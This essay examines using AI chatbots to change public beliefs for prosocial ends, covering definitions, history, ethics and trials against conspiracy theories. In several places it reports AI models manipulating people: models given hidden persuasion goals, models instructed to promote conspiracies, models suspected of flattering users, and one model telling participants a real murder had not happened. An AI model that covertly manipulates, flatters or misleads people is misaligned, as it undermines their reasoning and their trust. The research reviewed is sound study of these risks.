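# Using persuasive AI to shape public beliefs for prosocial ends: what it would take and who would run it

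## What prosocial AI persuasion is and where the idea comes from

Prosocial AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change people's beliefs or behaviour for their own benefit or the public's. Researchers have tried it against conspiracy beliefs and vaccine scepticism, and in appeals for charity. The hope that a well-meaning institution could talk large numbers of people out of false beliefs is much older than the technology, as are most of the objections to it.

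The best-known experiment is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to type out what they believed and why, and had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, argue back. One participant wrote that aliens had turned up at a mall in Miami. News reports described a fight among juveniles, but the participant doubted that every police officer in the city would come out for that, and rated the theory 78 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The chatbot replied that police often respond in force as a precaution, that video can mislead, and that a real encounter with aliens would have drawn attention around the world. The participant objected that a photo showed a figure surrounded by police, yet nobody had made an arrest. The chatbot suggested that officers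 might have detained someone briefly and let them go. By the end, the participant's rating had fallen to 12, a far larger change than the average. In the transcript, which appears in Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), the chatbot offers ordinary explanations that would fit what the participant described but cites no report on the Miami incident.

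### Terms

Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or action through communication they can inspect and reject. The Miami exchange was persuasion because the participant read the arguments, disputed some of them and could have kept believing the theory. A shop that moves sweets away from the till also changes what people do, but this isn't persuasion because it gives customers no argument to consider.

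Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. A chatbot that explains to a parent what a vaccine trial found is persuading. If it invents the death of a child down the road, it is manipulating, even if the vaccine is good and the parent's own child is safer for it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from Google DeepMind, have a useful pair of terms for this. Manipulation always does "process harm", because it undermines the person's reasoning, and it may or may not do "outcome harm" as well. A good cause can remove only the outcome harm. (Their vocabulary differs in one respect: they treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion and call the honest kind "rational persuasion".)

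The line is hard to draw in practice, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also acknowledges. In one arm of their experiment, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Such a model could make only true statements and still choose them one-sidedly. On their account, rational persuasion requires transparent goals, so true statements alone would not be enough.

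Prosocial persuasion is persuasion whose operator aims to benefit the audience or the public, whether or not it succeeds. A health agency that honestly promotes advice that later turns out to be wrong is still engaged in it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) applies the term to social media posts that ask for donations to real charities, and found that posts by a language model raised slightly more than posts by human writers. Using the same model to sell phone contracts for a company would not be prosocial persuasion. The term describes the operator's aim and doesn't guarantee that the tool is benign. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that language models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, depending on their instructions.

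The operator is the body that sets the goal of a campaign, pays for it and is accountable for it. If a health ministry commissions a vaccine chatbot, the operator is the ministry, not the company that trained the underlying model. Some AI persuasion has no operator. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, with or without intent. One of their cases is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google had no wish to convince him of that.

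In an open campaign, the operator tells the audience that an AI is speaking, for whom and to what end. A campaign that hides any of these is covert. The ministry's chatbot is open if it introduces itself as an AI run by the ministry to argue for the measles vaccine, and covert if it posts in a parents' forum as a mother of two. Identity disclosure means telling people that they are talking to an AI, and intent disclosure means telling them what the AI has been instructed to persuade them of. An operator can give one without the other. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told their participants that they were talking to an AI, but Rand told Nieman Lab that they disclosed its aim only in a later experiment. A charity that uses a language model to draft its appeals without saying so is also covert by this definition, even if it is open about its name and purpose. Few people would equate the charity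 with the chatbot posing as a mother, so it matters which fact an operator hides.

### Before language models

Public health campaigns are the clearest precedent for prosocial AI persuasion. In 1967, three years after the US Surgeon General's report on smoking and lung cancer, American regulators required broadcasters that carried cigarette advertising to also give airtime to messages against smoking. The purpose of these messages was clear to everyone, and smokers were free to ignore them. But every smoker got the same message and had no way to respond to it.

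Wartime governments made their propaganda more personal. In the First World War, the US Committee on Public Information recruited some 75,000 volunteers, the Four Minute Men, to give short speeches in cinemas while the projectionist changed reels. In the Second World War, Britain broadcast to Germany openly through the BBC and secretly through Gustav Siegfried Eins, a station launched in 1941 whose speaker posed as a disgruntled Prussian officer.

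Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008) popularised a different method, which keeps people's options the same but changes how they are presented. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. A nudge needs no argument, so it is not persuasion in the sense above. But the book made respectable the idea that a government may steer citizens towards what is good for them without forcing them.

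In *Conspiracy Theories*, Sunstein and his fellow Harvard law professor Vermeule (2009) also considered what a government should do about conspiracy theories that are false, harmful and unjustified. They argued that believers suffer from a "crippled epistemology" rather than mental illness, meaning that they have few sources of information and those sources agree with one another. Rebuttals from outside work badly because the theories are "self-sealing", since someone who thinks the government is behind a plot would expect it to deny this.

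Sunstein and Vermeule listed five things a government could do about conspiracy theories: ban them, tax those who spread them, argue against them, hire credible private parties to argue against them, or informally encourage such parties to help. Their proposal, "cognitive infiltration", combined the last three. Government agents or their allies would enter chat rooms, online networks and even physical meetings to raise doubts about a theory's facts and logic. Agents might do this openly, and Sunstein and Vermeule cited Arabic-speaking State Department officials who were already debating on radical Islamist websites. Agents might also take part anonymously, or even under false identities, which the two thought riskier but potentially more rewarding.

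They acknowledged that if the tactic came to light, the theory might become more entrenched, and any real member of the group who voiced doubts would look like a government agent. They added that this mutual distrust could be welcome if it made conspiracist groups harder to organise. They saw a similar problem with outside experts, whose credibility depends on the government not controlling them.

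The philosopher David Coady (2018) objected to Sunstein and Vermeule's whole proposal in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, arguing that many conspiracy theories are true, justified or useful, and that the proposal was unlikely to work and inconsistent with the values of liberal democracy. Sunstein and Vermeule had confined it to demonstrably false theories, and they conceded that some theories, such as Watergate, turn out to be true. But someone in government would still have to decide which theories are false, so the proposal depends heavily on their assumption of "a well-motivated government". They noted themselves that the Bush administration had promoted a false conspiracy theory linking Saddam Hussein to the September 11 attacks.

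The later chatbot experiments bear on their other premise, that believers tend to discount open rebuttal. The Miami participant knew that the other party was an AI and still changed position. If open argument can change believers' minds, there is much less reason for disguise. However, university researchers ran that chatbot, and Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people with more trust in institutions, so a government would have to earn believers' willingness to listen.

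Sunstein and Vermeule's agents were human, so a government could have employed only a limited number of them. By about 2020, when the language model GPT-3 could write passable short news stories, people who studied the risks of AI had begun to ask what would happen if software did the persuading. They reasoned that persuasion had always been limited by a shortage of personal attention. A canvasser changes few minds and a spouse or close friend probably changes more, and a chatbot could give everybody a similarly close companion. Some feared sudden mass delusion less than a slow worsening of public reasoning, in which the most aggressive ideologies got better at keeping their members. They also saw that the same systems could argue people out of conspiracy theories. Burtell and Woodside expected persuasive power to shift towards whoever had AI expertise, money, personal data and few regulatory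 barriers, and warned that an operator who could address millions of people directly might change mass opinion quickly. They considered four responses (prohibition, identification of AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies) and thought none of them foolproof. Their concern applies to benevolent operators too, since they would have the same power.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

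One person's fall from 78 to 12 does not show that a chatbot works, because people answer the same question differently on different days, and those who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one next time. Costello and colleagues therefore ran their study much like a drug trial. After everyone rated their belief, the researchers randomly assigned about 60% of them to discuss their theory with the AI and the rest to have a similar conversation with it about a neutral topic. Everyone then rated the belief again. The persuasive effect is the change in the treated group minus the change in the control group.

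Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 200 people believe their town is hiding contamination in the tap water. Half of them discuss it with a chatbot, and half discuss gardening. Their average ratings come out like this:

| Group | Before | Just after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water conversation | 70 | 58 | 62 |
| Gardening conversation | 70 | 68 | 68 |

The treated group fell by 12 points and the control group by 2, so the effect is 10 points. A press release might report that belief fell by 17%, which is 12 divided by 70 and ignores the control group. To compare the effect with results from studies that use other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the effect is 0.5 standard deviations. At the two-month follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 6 points.

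A follow-up can overstate the lasting effect when people drop out. If only 80 of the 100 people in each group answered, a cautious analyst assumes that the missing 20 went back to 70. The group averages become 63.6 and 68.4, and the lasting effect shrinks to 4.8 points. Costello and colleagues applied the same check to the 14% of participants who did not return and still found an effect of 12.7 points.

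Standard deviations need care, because they depend on who takes part. In their first study Costello and colleagues reported an effect of 16.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.8 to 19.7, and this came to 1.15 standard deviations. With a less attentive sample from another survey supplier they got 11 points, about two thirds as much, but only 0.53 standard deviations, less than half. The ratings in that sample were more spread out. (These are the figures as first published. The corrected files that they released in September 2026, under the title *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reduce the main sample from 2,190 to 2,044 people and leave the average fall at about 20% of starting belief, still present after two months.)

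What a persuasion study measures depends on its control group. If the control group chats about gardening, the study measures the effect of the argument compared with no argument. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that favoured one side, so their comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading material. A health ministry would want to know this, because leaflets are cheap. Caffier and colleagues showed every participant six appeals, so their study can compare a language model with human writers but can't show how much people would have given without an appeal.

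People who hear a case against their belief may change their answers to please the researchers. A control conversation can't remove this problem, because only people who heard the case can guess which answer the researchers hope for. Burtell and Woodside draw on the psychologist Carl Hovland, who distinguished opinions (the answers people give to a question) from attitudes (their inclination to approach or avoid something). A person can give a new answer without behaving differently, so some researchers also measure actions. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to commit in principle and then asked them for money. Caffier and colleagues let participants give away part of a bonus, but the bonus was ten cents, so we can learn little from it about larger sacrifices.

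### The decisions an operator has to make

A health ministry that wanted to use such a chatbot to raise measles vaccination rates would first have to decide which belief to promote and on what evidence. It would need a persuasive and truthful chatbot, and hesitant parents willing to talk to the chatbot. It would also have to decide how much to disclose to those parents, and whether to run the chatbot itself or leave that to a doctors' association or a university, which parents who distrust the government might be more willing to listen to. The campaign would need a legal basis and oversight by someone outside the ministry with the power to read the conversations and stop them. These decisions affect one another. For example, if parents won't talk to a chatbot that carries the ministry's name, the ministry will be tempted to leave its name off.

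## Deciding which beliefs to promote

Persuasion is easiest to justify for facts, harder for policies and hardest for values. A health ministry that wants more children vaccinated against measles could use its chatbot to promote the fact that the vaccine does not cause autism, the contested policy that schools should turn away unvaccinated children, or the value judgment that the safety of other people's babies matters more than a parent's freedom to choose.

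Researchers have mostly tried to change beliefs about factual questions. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) lists conspiracy theories, vaccine hesitancy and climate denial as the false beliefs that studies have tried to counter with language models. Vaccine hesitancy differs from the other two because a parent can hesitate to vaccinate a child without believing anything false.

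### Facts, policies and values

The evidence against a link between the measles vaccine and autism is very strong. Danish researchers who followed more than 650,000 children found that vaccinated children were no more likely to develop autism than unvaccinated children. A parent who believes in the link shares the ministry's goal of a healthy child but is mistaken about how to achieve it, so the ministry can justify the correction by the parent's own aims. Outsiders can also check the ministry's claim against the studies. The number of people who dispute the claim doesn't matter, because public doubt can grow without the evidence getting weaker, as it did when tobacco companies funded decades of doubt about smoking and cancer.

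Parents who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the school rule, because one may worry most about outbreaks and another about the education of the children the school sends home. *Epistemic Paternalism, Epistemic Permissivism, and Standpoint Epistemology* (Jackson, 2020) gives a reason to leave many such disagreements alone. It starts from epistemic permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make more than one conclusion rational. Someone keen to believe truths will accept a claim on modest evidence, while someone keen to avoid errors will wait for more. If both standards are reasonable, a person who reaches a different conclusion has not necessarily reasoned badly, so the usual justification for correcting them no longer applies.

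This applies to some factual questions too. Suppose a new vaccine has one good trial behind it. A parent could reasonably accept it or wait for more data, but could not reasonably be certain that it is poison. On Jackson's account, a persuader may be justified in trying to change the minds of parents who are certain it is poison, but not of those who are waiting. Jackson is discussing interference without consent, so the objection only partly applies to a chatbot that people choose to talk to. But the ministry would still need a better reason for running the chatbot than that the waiting parents are confused.

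Governments face a further problem when they promote opinions about policies, because citizens' opinions are meant to control what the government does. Before the 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union, the British government spent about £9 million on a leaflet, sent to every household, that argued for staying in. Critics objected that it was using public money to sway the voters whose decision it had asked for. A government chatbot that argued with each voter individually would deserve the same objection, and the objection would be stronger if the chatbot were more persuasive than a leaflet.

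When the ministry promotes values, it can no longer appeal to the parent's own aims, because it is trying to change those aims. It also can't claim expertise, since its officials know more than most parents about measles but not about how much liberty is worth. A chatbot might still help a parent notice that two of their values conflict. People also argue about values, and the campaigners who turned the public against slavery were right to do so. But they were citizens arguing with other citizens, who could answer them on equal terms. A state that adjusts its citizens' values to suit its programme is much harder to defend.

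These categories overlap in practice. Calling a vaccine safe means saying that its risks are low enough to accept, which is partly a value judgement. McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids* describes a hypothetical case in which public health officials use persuasive AI to promote a new vaccine that needs uptake above 95%. People who weigh the vaccine's risks and benefits differently will see the campaign as political and may campaign against it. A ministry could reduce this problem by restricting its chatbot to factual claims and leaving the decision to parents. But some parents would accept every fact and still refuse, which is a difficulty for officials who are judged by the number of vaccinations.

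### When the official view is wrong

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergies to keep peanuts away from them until the age of three. The advice had little evidence behind it, and the academy dropped it in 2008. A trial of 640 such infants, published in 2015, found that about 17% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic at the age of five, compared with 3% of those who ate them regularly. The more persuasively a chatbot had promoted the official advice in 2003, the more children it would have left allergic.

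The peanut advice was official but not well supported, so an operator should look at the evidence for a claim as well as who endorses it. This would have been hard in 2003, when parents who ignored the advice would have looked misinformed. Telling a model to stick to accurate claims would not have helped much, because a model can only check a claim against what people have written, and that included the paediatricians' advice.

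Some well-supported claims will also turn out to be wrong, so an operator needs a way to correct beliefs it has spread. Costello and colleagues found that their chatbot's effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months, and there is no obvious reason why a mistaken belief would fade faster. An open operator can keep a record of what its chatbot claimed and write to the people it persuaded, but a covert operator can't write to them without revealing itself. Correcting a claim is also easier if the operator originally stated it with the right confidence. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that it was a "fact" that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it later had to accept that the virus spreads through the air. It could have withdrawn "we have little evidence of this so far" much more easily.

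Official views can also move away from the evidence for political reasons. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its web page on autism to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. Any chatbot instructed to follow the agency's guidance would have had to change its answer that day, though the studies of the measles vaccine had not changed.

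### Arguments for choosing on people's behalf

Philosophers have debated a similar problem since 1991, when Alvin Goldman defended what he called epistemic paternalism ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). His main example was a judge who keeps a defendant's criminal record from the jury, because jurors tend to give it too much weight and will probably reach a more accurate verdict without it. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij later defined the idea, as Croce (2020) explains in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*. Under his definition, someone acts paternalistically if they interfere with another person's freedom to inquire as they see fit, without consulting that person, in order to make that person epistemically better off, for example by giving them more accurate beliefs.

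The argument in favour is that people often can't see their own biases, so they can't be relied on to correct them. Croce describes a recruiter who is prejudiced against female applicants without knowing it. A colleague quietly gives him CVs with the names removed, and he judges the applicants better as a result. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that interference like this can make informed inquiry easier. As a safeguard, he adds an alignment condition, which requires that the interferer's other reasons favour the interference, or at least not count against it.

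Emma Bullock's *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* presents defenders of epistemic paternalism with a dilemma about why better beliefs are valuable. If they are valuable because they make people's lives go better, then epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism. If they are valuable in themselves, that value has to outweigh people's sovereignty over their own minds, and Bullock thinks it almost never does. Croce replies that sovereignty matters less where a person lacks the competence to direct their own inquiry, as Jerry does when he reads CVs. This saves the argument for a limited range of cases. It would be dangerous for a ministry to rely on this reply, though, because a ministry can easily come to regard everyone who disagrees with it as incompetent.

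Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, note that Goldman himself thought much depends on the power of the controller, the scope of the control and the rights of citizens. The courtroom he describes does well by these standards. Jurors accept their role knowing that the judge will withhold some evidence, the rules for withholding it are public, and a higher court can review the decision. A ministry that posed as an ordinary parent in an online forum would meet none of these conditions.

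An open campaign hardly needs epistemic paternalism to justify it. A parent who starts a conversation with a chatbot labelled as the ministry's vaccine adviser has agreed to hear its case. The ministry also mainly wants to prevent outbreaks, which kill babies too young for the vaccine, and preventing harm to others is a much less controversial reason for a government to act than improving people's minds. Epistemic paternalism becomes relevant when the ministry hides its role or leaves out facts that might put parents off.

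Supporters can also point out that others already influence parents' beliefs before the ministry does. Parents hear from relatives, activists and people who sell alternatives to vaccines, and algorithms select much of what they read. Fabien Medvecky, a contributor to Bernal and Axtell's collection, goes further and rejects the assumption that people can and want to know things independently of others. In his view, we interfere with one another's beliefs all the time, and we need to.

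This is a good reason for the ministry to speak up, but it doesn't justify copying the methods of its rivals. Every other would-be persuader, including the activists, can give the same reason. The ministry's best answer is that its claims have better evidence. That is true of autism, but the answer doesn't help with the school rule or the value of freedom, where the ministry would just be a party with a larger budget than the others in the dispute.

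### Autonomy, publicity and diversity

The most common objection to using AI this way is that people have a right to make up their own minds. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns that nudging through large-scale AI systems could invisibly shape what whole societies think and turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". But a chatbot that argues is not nudging. McKenna considers someone who thinks over a chatbot's arguments for lower taxes on the rich and becomes less confident that those taxes should rise. It is hard to say what this person did wrong, since they responded to new reasons, as rational people do.

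Autonomy is a better objection to one-sided selection. Jackson counts highlighting one explanation and omitting the others as interference, even if every statement is true. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, adds that this can backfire, because evidence on one question affects what people believe about others. The measles vaccine, for example, slightly raises the risk of a fever-related seizure in the following two weeks. These seizures are frightening but rarely do lasting harm. If the chatbot leaves them out to avoid scaring parents, it may get a child vaccinated, but if the child then has a seizure, the parents may conclude that the child has epilepsy or that the ministry lied about everything else. To avoid this, the ministry would have to know what else each parent believes, and Joshi thinks paternalists rarely know enough. A chatbot that asks questions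 might have somewhat more information than a leaflet's author, but only what the parent chooses to share.

The publicity condition is one way to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence. Thaler and Sunstein, in *Nudge*, take it from the philosopher John Rawls. It says that a government must not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. They support it partly for a practical reason, since a government that breaks the rule faces embarrassment or worse if the truth comes out. But it matters more to them that a government owes its citizens respect and should not treat them as things to manipulate.

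The condition is weaker than it looks, because a government can meet it without publishing anything. In its entry on publicity, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates hypothetical publicity from actual publicity, that is, whether a policy could survive disclosure from whether anyone discloses it. Sunstein's own later proposal with Vermeule, that government agents might enter conspiracist groups under false identities, shows the difficulty. The two professors defended the policy in an academic journal, so one could say that it passed. But no agent could have defended a particular false identity to the people it was meant to fool. An operator that takes the condition seriously should therefore apply it to each conversation as well as to the programme: would the chatbot still work if the parent could read its instructions? (Experiments on disclosure suggest that the answer is often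 yes.)

Some philosophers reject publicity altogether. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that the right action is the one with the best consequences, and that an action might be right only if it stays secret. Bernard Williams called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors. In such a system, a few enlightened people would know the real reasons for their actions, and everyone else would hold whatever beliefs the few found useful. Williams objected to this relationship between rulers and ruled, so his objection applies even if the rulers make no mistakes.

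In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know against an attack by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who side with Sidgwick. Their side has a point about exceptional cases, but a permanent system for persuading millions of people is not one. A charity might believe that people should give away a third of their income but ask for a hundredth, because it expects that asking for a third would raise less, and few would call that tyranny. A permanent persuasion system would require many employees to keep its secret, and other governments with worse aims could adopt the same justification.

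Williams's complaint can also apply to a fairly open campaign. Britain offers schoolchildren a flu vaccine partly to protect their grandparents. A chatbot could name its operator and its aim, say nothing false, and still tell parents only about the benefit to the child. The parents would then be acting on different reasons from the government's. The chatbot could easily fix this by also mentioning the benefit to grandparents.

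The last objection is that successful persuasion would leave a society with too few different views. *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) argues that democracies are better than even well-meaning technocrats at identifying people's interests, because democracies foster diversity. McKenna thinks AI makes the danger worse, whether or not it persuades better than people do. Only a few companies can build the leading models, and their systems can produce arguments in enormous quantities, so even well-intentioned companies could come to decide which arguments the public hears.

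The peanut story supports this objection. One clue that the official advice was wrong came from comparing Jewish children in Britain with Jewish children in Israel, where babies commonly ate peanut snacks. The children in Britain were about ten times as likely to be allergic. If a persuader had talked parents everywhere into following the advice, researchers could not have made this comparison. Defenders of persuasion can reply that researchers can keep studying vaccines even if nobody believes that vaccines cause autism. This seems right for well-tested claims, provided that researchers remain free to dispute them and the chatbot mentions serious disputes where they exist. The reply is much less convincing for policies, because places learn from one another by trying different ones.

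### Letting a procedure choose the direction

An operator could ask which way people's opinions move when they think about a contested policy under good conditions, instead of picking a side itself. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) turns this idea into a test for language models. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens about some policies, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the policies in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change between the two surveys estimates how the wider public's views would change if it had time to deliberate.

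Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. Some concerned taxes, benefits, voting rules or energy, such as a wealth tax on the richest taxpayers or an end to emissions from coal by 2035. More than half, from a forum sponsored by Meta, concerned how chatbots should behave. The researchers then recruited 4,088 people in the United States and asked each about the proposals on one of twelve topics. Three quarters of them discussed that topic with one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1), and the rest talked to a model about travel. In the policy conversations, the models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. The researchers did not instruct any of the models to persuade.

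The conversations averaged ten minutes and fewer than seven messages from the participant. About 44% of participants in the policy conversations said their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, counting moves in either direction. Some of that movement is ordinary variation in people's answers.

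Hewitt and colleagues compared each proposal's average shift after the conversations with its average shift in the original poll. Proposals that gained more support in the polls tended to gain more in the conversations, both for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). This association held within political parties and among people with different starting opinions. It did not appear in the group that talked about travel, so contact with a chatbot alone can't explain it.

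But the conversations did not bring people closer together. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls, but after the conversations it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. This rise was not clearly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it does not establish that the models polarised anyone. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed in the conversations. The researchers suspect that models flatter their users more than a political opponent would, but did not confirm this. Poll participants also meet people who disagree with them, which may matter and which a chatbot can't replace.

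The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much more than others, so an operator can't assume that switching models will remove a bias. A chatbot with no instruction to persuade isn't neutral either. Opinions moved in one direction in these conversations even though nobody had chosen it, presumably because of what the models had learned in training.

Hewitt and colleagues say that developers should not train models to score well on their benchmark. A model can move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by quite different means, so a developer who rewarded it for matching the poll results might end up with one that flatters or misleads people into the approved opinion. A model might also do better than a poll, for instance by supplying a fact that the briefing materials left out, and it would score lower on the benchmark as a result. The polls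 are also limited because experts still choose the briefing materials and the data come only from the United States. Opinions go out of date too, which is why the researchers left out immigration.

A ministry could still use the benchmark as a warning. If its chatbot moved people in the opposite direction from a careful deliberation, someone should read the transcripts to find out why. But the ministry couldn't use the benchmark to show that its cause is right. A deliberative poll has authority because its participants heard both sides and questioned the experts. If a chatbot talks everyone else into the participants' conclusion, they reach it without going through that process.

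### Who should set the goal

The same problem limits what an operator can take from a citizens' assembly, which works much like a deliberative poll but ends in recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the country's abortion law in 2017, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. Advocates on both sides campaigned before the vote, and the Irish Supreme Court had ruled in 1995 that the government may not spend public money to promote one side of a referendum. The assembly's recommendation led to a public vote but did not authorise anyone to persuade the public to accept it. Assemblies can deal with policies and values, which experts can't settle, and they would be well placed to decide whether a ministry should run a persuasive chatbot on a given subject at all. However, they are slow, and citizens who meet for a few weekends are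 not the best judges of a clinical trial.

Expert consensus is a better guide to facts. A panel of scientists can say how strong the evidence is, and a good panel will also say where its members disagree. The peanut advice shows that experts can reach agreement based on very little evidence, so the panel should publish the evidence for its conclusions. It should also be independent of the operator, because otherwise a new minister could change what it presents as fact. Scientists are less useful for deciding what people should do, because their recommendations include judgements about acceptable risk that they have no special authority to make.

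A legislature has the authority that both of these lack. It can publicly set a campaign's budget and purpose, and voters can remove its members if they dislike the result. But a parliamentary majority can't make a claim true, and on contested policies its mandate is circular, because the majority would be paying to persuade the people who are supposed to judge it. A mandate is most convincing when it is narrow. A parliament could authorise a campaign to correct false beliefs about the measles vaccine, leave the list of claims to an independent scientific panel, and require a new vote before the chatbot argues for anything else. The ministry then couldn't extend the campaign to the school rule on its own, although an auditor would still have to check that the chatbot kept to the list.

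## What AI conversations have changed in trials

The best evidence that chatbots can get people to believe true claims comes from studies of conspiracy theories. Several research teams have found that people who believe a conspiracy theory become less sure of it after talking to a language model. Results for vaccines are mixed, and in the trial with the fairest comparison, a chatbot did no better than a government leaflet.

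### Conspiracy theories

Most of this research builds on the 2024 experiment in which Costello and colleagues lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months. In June 2026, *Science*, which published the experiment, issued an expression of concern, a formal notice that a paper may contain errors. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reanalysed the raw data and told the journal that the results kept the same direction, statistical significance and rough size.

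The corrected files that Costello and colleagues released in September contain data on 748 people from the first study and 1,346 from the second. Only the first study had follow-up surveys, after ten days and two months, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes from little more than a third of the sample.

Independent replications are more reassuring than the reanalysis. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), found in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots also reduce belief in conspiracy theories about health.

 

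A gentler chatbot that prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory also made them less sure of it, according to *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, so the basic result no longer depends on one dataset.

Researchers know less about what people do after these conversations. In their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts. The posts improved greatly when the AI had argued against a conspiracy theory and changed little when it had argued for one. This is encouraging, but nobody outside the experiment read the posts.

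Many of the theories in the 2024 experiment were old, and investigators had spent years rebutting them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could help when few facts are known. They ran one experiment in the days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 people who held a conspiratorial view of the shooting. They ran another about a week after the activist Charlie Kirk was murdered in September 2025, with 1,042 people who held such a view of the killing. Half the participants discussed their theory with a version of Google's Gemini, a quarter read a list of 15 checked facts, and a quarter debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

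Compared with the conversation about pets, the conversation about the theory reduced belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, about half the effect on older theories. It also reduced belief much more than the list of facts did, with differences of 5.6 and 6.5 points. But it raised trust in the official explanation only in the Kirk experiment, and not clearly more than the list did there. It had no effect on support for political violence, which was already low.

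Dropout was a problem in the Trump experiment, where 32 people left during the debunking conversation and three left the one about pets. The researchers cautiously counted everyone who left as unchanged. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered. A government chatbot that made this error in the week of an assassination could easily start a new conspiracy theory.

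We don't know whether these effects lasted, because the follow-up surveys asked about different events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught another gunman on his property. Among the 270 believers who returned, those who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden. The larger Kirk follow-up, with 872 people and an analysis registered in advance, found no effect on beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

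Using a chatbot this early is also risky, because some events really are conspiracies and the operator may not know which ones in the first week. The researchers hope that a chatbot would fail to talk people out of believing in a real conspiracy, but this depends on evidence of the plot being available. Until then, an operator could more safely have its chatbot explain what is still unknown than argue that there was no plot.

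### Antisemitism

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test, because they are centuries old and tied to prejudice. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories. The study was supported by the ADL (Anti-Defamation League), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The most popular theory was that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some participants discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others discussed working from home with it. A third group only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

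The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the conversation about work, and by 9.3 points compared with the warning. The warning made it obvious which answer the researchers wanted but lowered belief by only about 4 points, so participants' wish to please the researchers probably explains little of the chatbot's effect.

About five weeks later, 896 participants answered again. Among those who had discussed their theory, average belief had fallen from 82 before the conversation to 67 just after it, and was now 70. This rise reversed a fifth of the initial drop, but it understates how much of the effect was lost because ratings in the control group had also drifted down in the meantime. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the original change remained. This is only a rough guide to how much of the chatbot's effect survived, because their method measures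 how well each person's immediate change predicts their later change, whatever caused it. A direct comparison of the groups also found that belief was still lower among those who had discussed their theory.

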